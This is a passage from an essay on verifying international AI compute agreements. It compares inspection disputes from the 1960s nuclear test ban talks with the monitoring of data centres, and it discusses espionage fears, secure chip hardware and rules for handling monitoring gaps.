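In August 1960, according to TIME, Moscow proposed three on-site inspections in response to an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew the proposal in November 1961. In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept what he believed was an American offer of two to four inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, traces this belief to two informal conversations held without an interpreter. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had mentioned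 eight to ten.

By February 1963, in the nuclear test ban talks, the United States had lowered its demand to seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no seismologist had produced either one.

A calculation can show what the four extra inspections would buy. Suppose 20 tremors a year remain suspicious after seismologists have ruled out the rest, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always uncovers a test:

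| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Found with 3 inspections | Found with 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

The percentages are the chance of finding at least one test. If better seismometers cut the list to ten tremors, three inspections would have a 30% chance of finding a single test, nearly as good as seven inspections with the longer list. Such calculations can't determine whether 35% is enough, because that depends on how much damage one secret test could do and how likely a government is to risk being caught.

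Technical uncertainty gave both sides grounds for argument. The American government believed that the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, while The Harvard Crimson wrote in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the insistence on inspections appear unwarranted. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, quote Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalling a less plausible objection from the military, that the Soviets could cheat by testing behind the moon.

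Compromising on five inspections probably wouldn't have saved the full ban. On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused even one, saying it would help spies. Ten days later, the two sides agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where they could detect tests without inspections. Underground testing, which the treaty didn't cover, went on for another three decades. An AI agreement could similarly cover only very large runs at known sites, but it would leave out fine-tuning and small clusters.

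### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Khrushchev's fear of spies is central to Daley's argument, which appeared on the national security site War on the Rocks. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He expects secrecy and doubt to reinforce each other:

1. A state that fears espionage limits what the verifier can see.
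2. The verifier is then less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

Daley thinks AI will speed up this cycle, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what better software could extract from the same records in ten years. A more capable monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

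AI data centres are particularly awkward to inspect because the same building may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. Daley takes a comparison from the work behind Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may expose valuable processes unrelated to weapons. A large training cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can have both civilian and military uses.

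The history of the test ban supports only part of this argument. Moscow did limit inspections because it saw them as espionage. But the number of inspections the United States demanded fell from 20 to seven while seismology was improving. Under the cycle, it should have risen. Better sensors can reduce the need for access if they leave fewer ambiguous cases to investigate.

Baker's history is also more encouraging. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the two superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. They built trust in stages, allowing inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, though few attempts to cheat are known and a successful one might have gone undetected. Baker expects similar results for AI only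 if researchers first develop inspection methods that protect secrets.

The cycle is probably strongest where alarms are frequent. Every false alarm that leads to a data request exposes an honest operator's records. With the figures above, 73 honest sites a year would receive a data request, and halving the false-alarm rate would halve that number. Collecting more data from every site might improve detection, but it would expose more secrets at all 1,000.

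Scher and Thiergart's view that physical access can substitute for missing technology conflicts with Daley less than it seems to, because they assume governments have enough political will to let inspectors in, while Daley asks what would destroy that will. The kind of access also matters, since counting chips and checking seals exposes few secrets, whereas interviews with staff can reveal a legitimate project as well as a hidden one.

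Some designs would let the verifier resolve an alarm without seeing the underlying data. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

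Even yes-or-no answers can reveal details if the verifier asks often enough. A daily report on whether a site is running a large job would show when each job began and ended. Daley therefore wants designers to test how much information a system leaks over many queries and in combination with other sources, and to limit how long the verifier keeps the data. The inspected party should also be able to check what the verifier collected. He calls this requirement "filterability" and acknowledges that nobody has shown it can work against a hostile state.

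He also suggests that both sides test possible evasions together before they negotiate, using agreed assumptions and publishing the uncertainty in the results. This would make it harder for opponents to present every imaginable trick as a reason to reject the agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested ideas for monitoring nuclear tests before governments agreed on the comprehensive ban, but its work took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

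### What to do when the view is lost

Sometimes the problem is that the readings stop. A meter may fail, a network link may break, or an operator may turn the inspectors away. The verifier then needs a rule for what to assume and what to demand:

| Rule | Cost if the operator is honest | Cost if the operator is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the view to return | Lingering suspicion | The run continues in the meantime |
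| Presume compliance | None | Cutting off the sensor becomes an easy way to cheat |
| Require a halt | Lost computing time and interrupted services | Little, if the verifier can confirm the halt |

Presuming compliance can work for a while. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without an agreed system of inspections. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, counts this as an early success because the pause lasted nearly three years. But the arrangement gave neither side a way to settle its suspicions. Some American officials worried that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret, and doubts about verification complicated the talks on a permanent ban. The pause ended when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961.

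Waiting is reasonable if the missing evidence will still exist when access returns. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras that monitored parts of its nuclear programme, including the manufacture of centrifuges for enriching uranium. Most of the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings. In June 2022, it had cameras removed. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and would not be able to restore the record. Inspectors could no longer use the production record to help rule out a secret enrichment plant, though the gap didn't prove that Iran had built one.

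A verifier could reduce this risk for a data centre by keeping recordings in a sealed device on site, with encrypted copies elsewhere. If a political dispute cut off access for a month, the evidence would still be there afterwards. Storing recordings this way wouldn't help if the sensor itself had stopped working.

Waiting becomes riskier as the gap gets longer. If the 10,000-chip site in the running example went unmonitored for a week, it could perform about 2.4×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is 12% of a limit of 2×10^25 FLOP, but enough for about eight fine-tuning jobs of the size assumed earlier. A verifier enforcing a rule aimed only at large runs can therefore tolerate a gap of several weeks, as long as it counts all of the gap as possible hidden training. If the rule also covers fine-tuning, the verifier can tolerate a gap of only hours.

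Requiring a halt removes most of the danger but is expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips for a day would cost $480,000. If 1,000 sites of that size each lost contact for one day a year, the halts would cost $480 million a year, even if every operator was honest. Customers who depended on the models would also lose service. The operator could avoid some of this by disconnecting only the fast links between groups of chips and continuing to serve users.

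A verifier can confirm that a site has halted more easily than it can confirm what the site is computing. A site that has shut down its chips gives off little heat and draws little power, so the verifier could use thermal images or electricity records that would be too coarse to distinguish training from inference. A partial halt would be harder to confirm from outside, because the chips would still be drawing power.

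An automatic halt also gives the verifier, or anyone who can disable its equipment, a way to shut down a competitor. The agreement would therefore have to consider who caused the gap. If the verifier's meter fails, the operator could keep working under a temporary replacement, with the missing hours counted against an agreed allowance. If the operator refuses access or cuts a cable, the halt could begin at once and last until inspectors have checked the site. When the cause is unclear, a short wait followed by a halt would limit both the harm to an honest operator and the time available to a dishonest one. The agreement should also name the person who can order the halt, so that a dispute over authority doesn't delay it.
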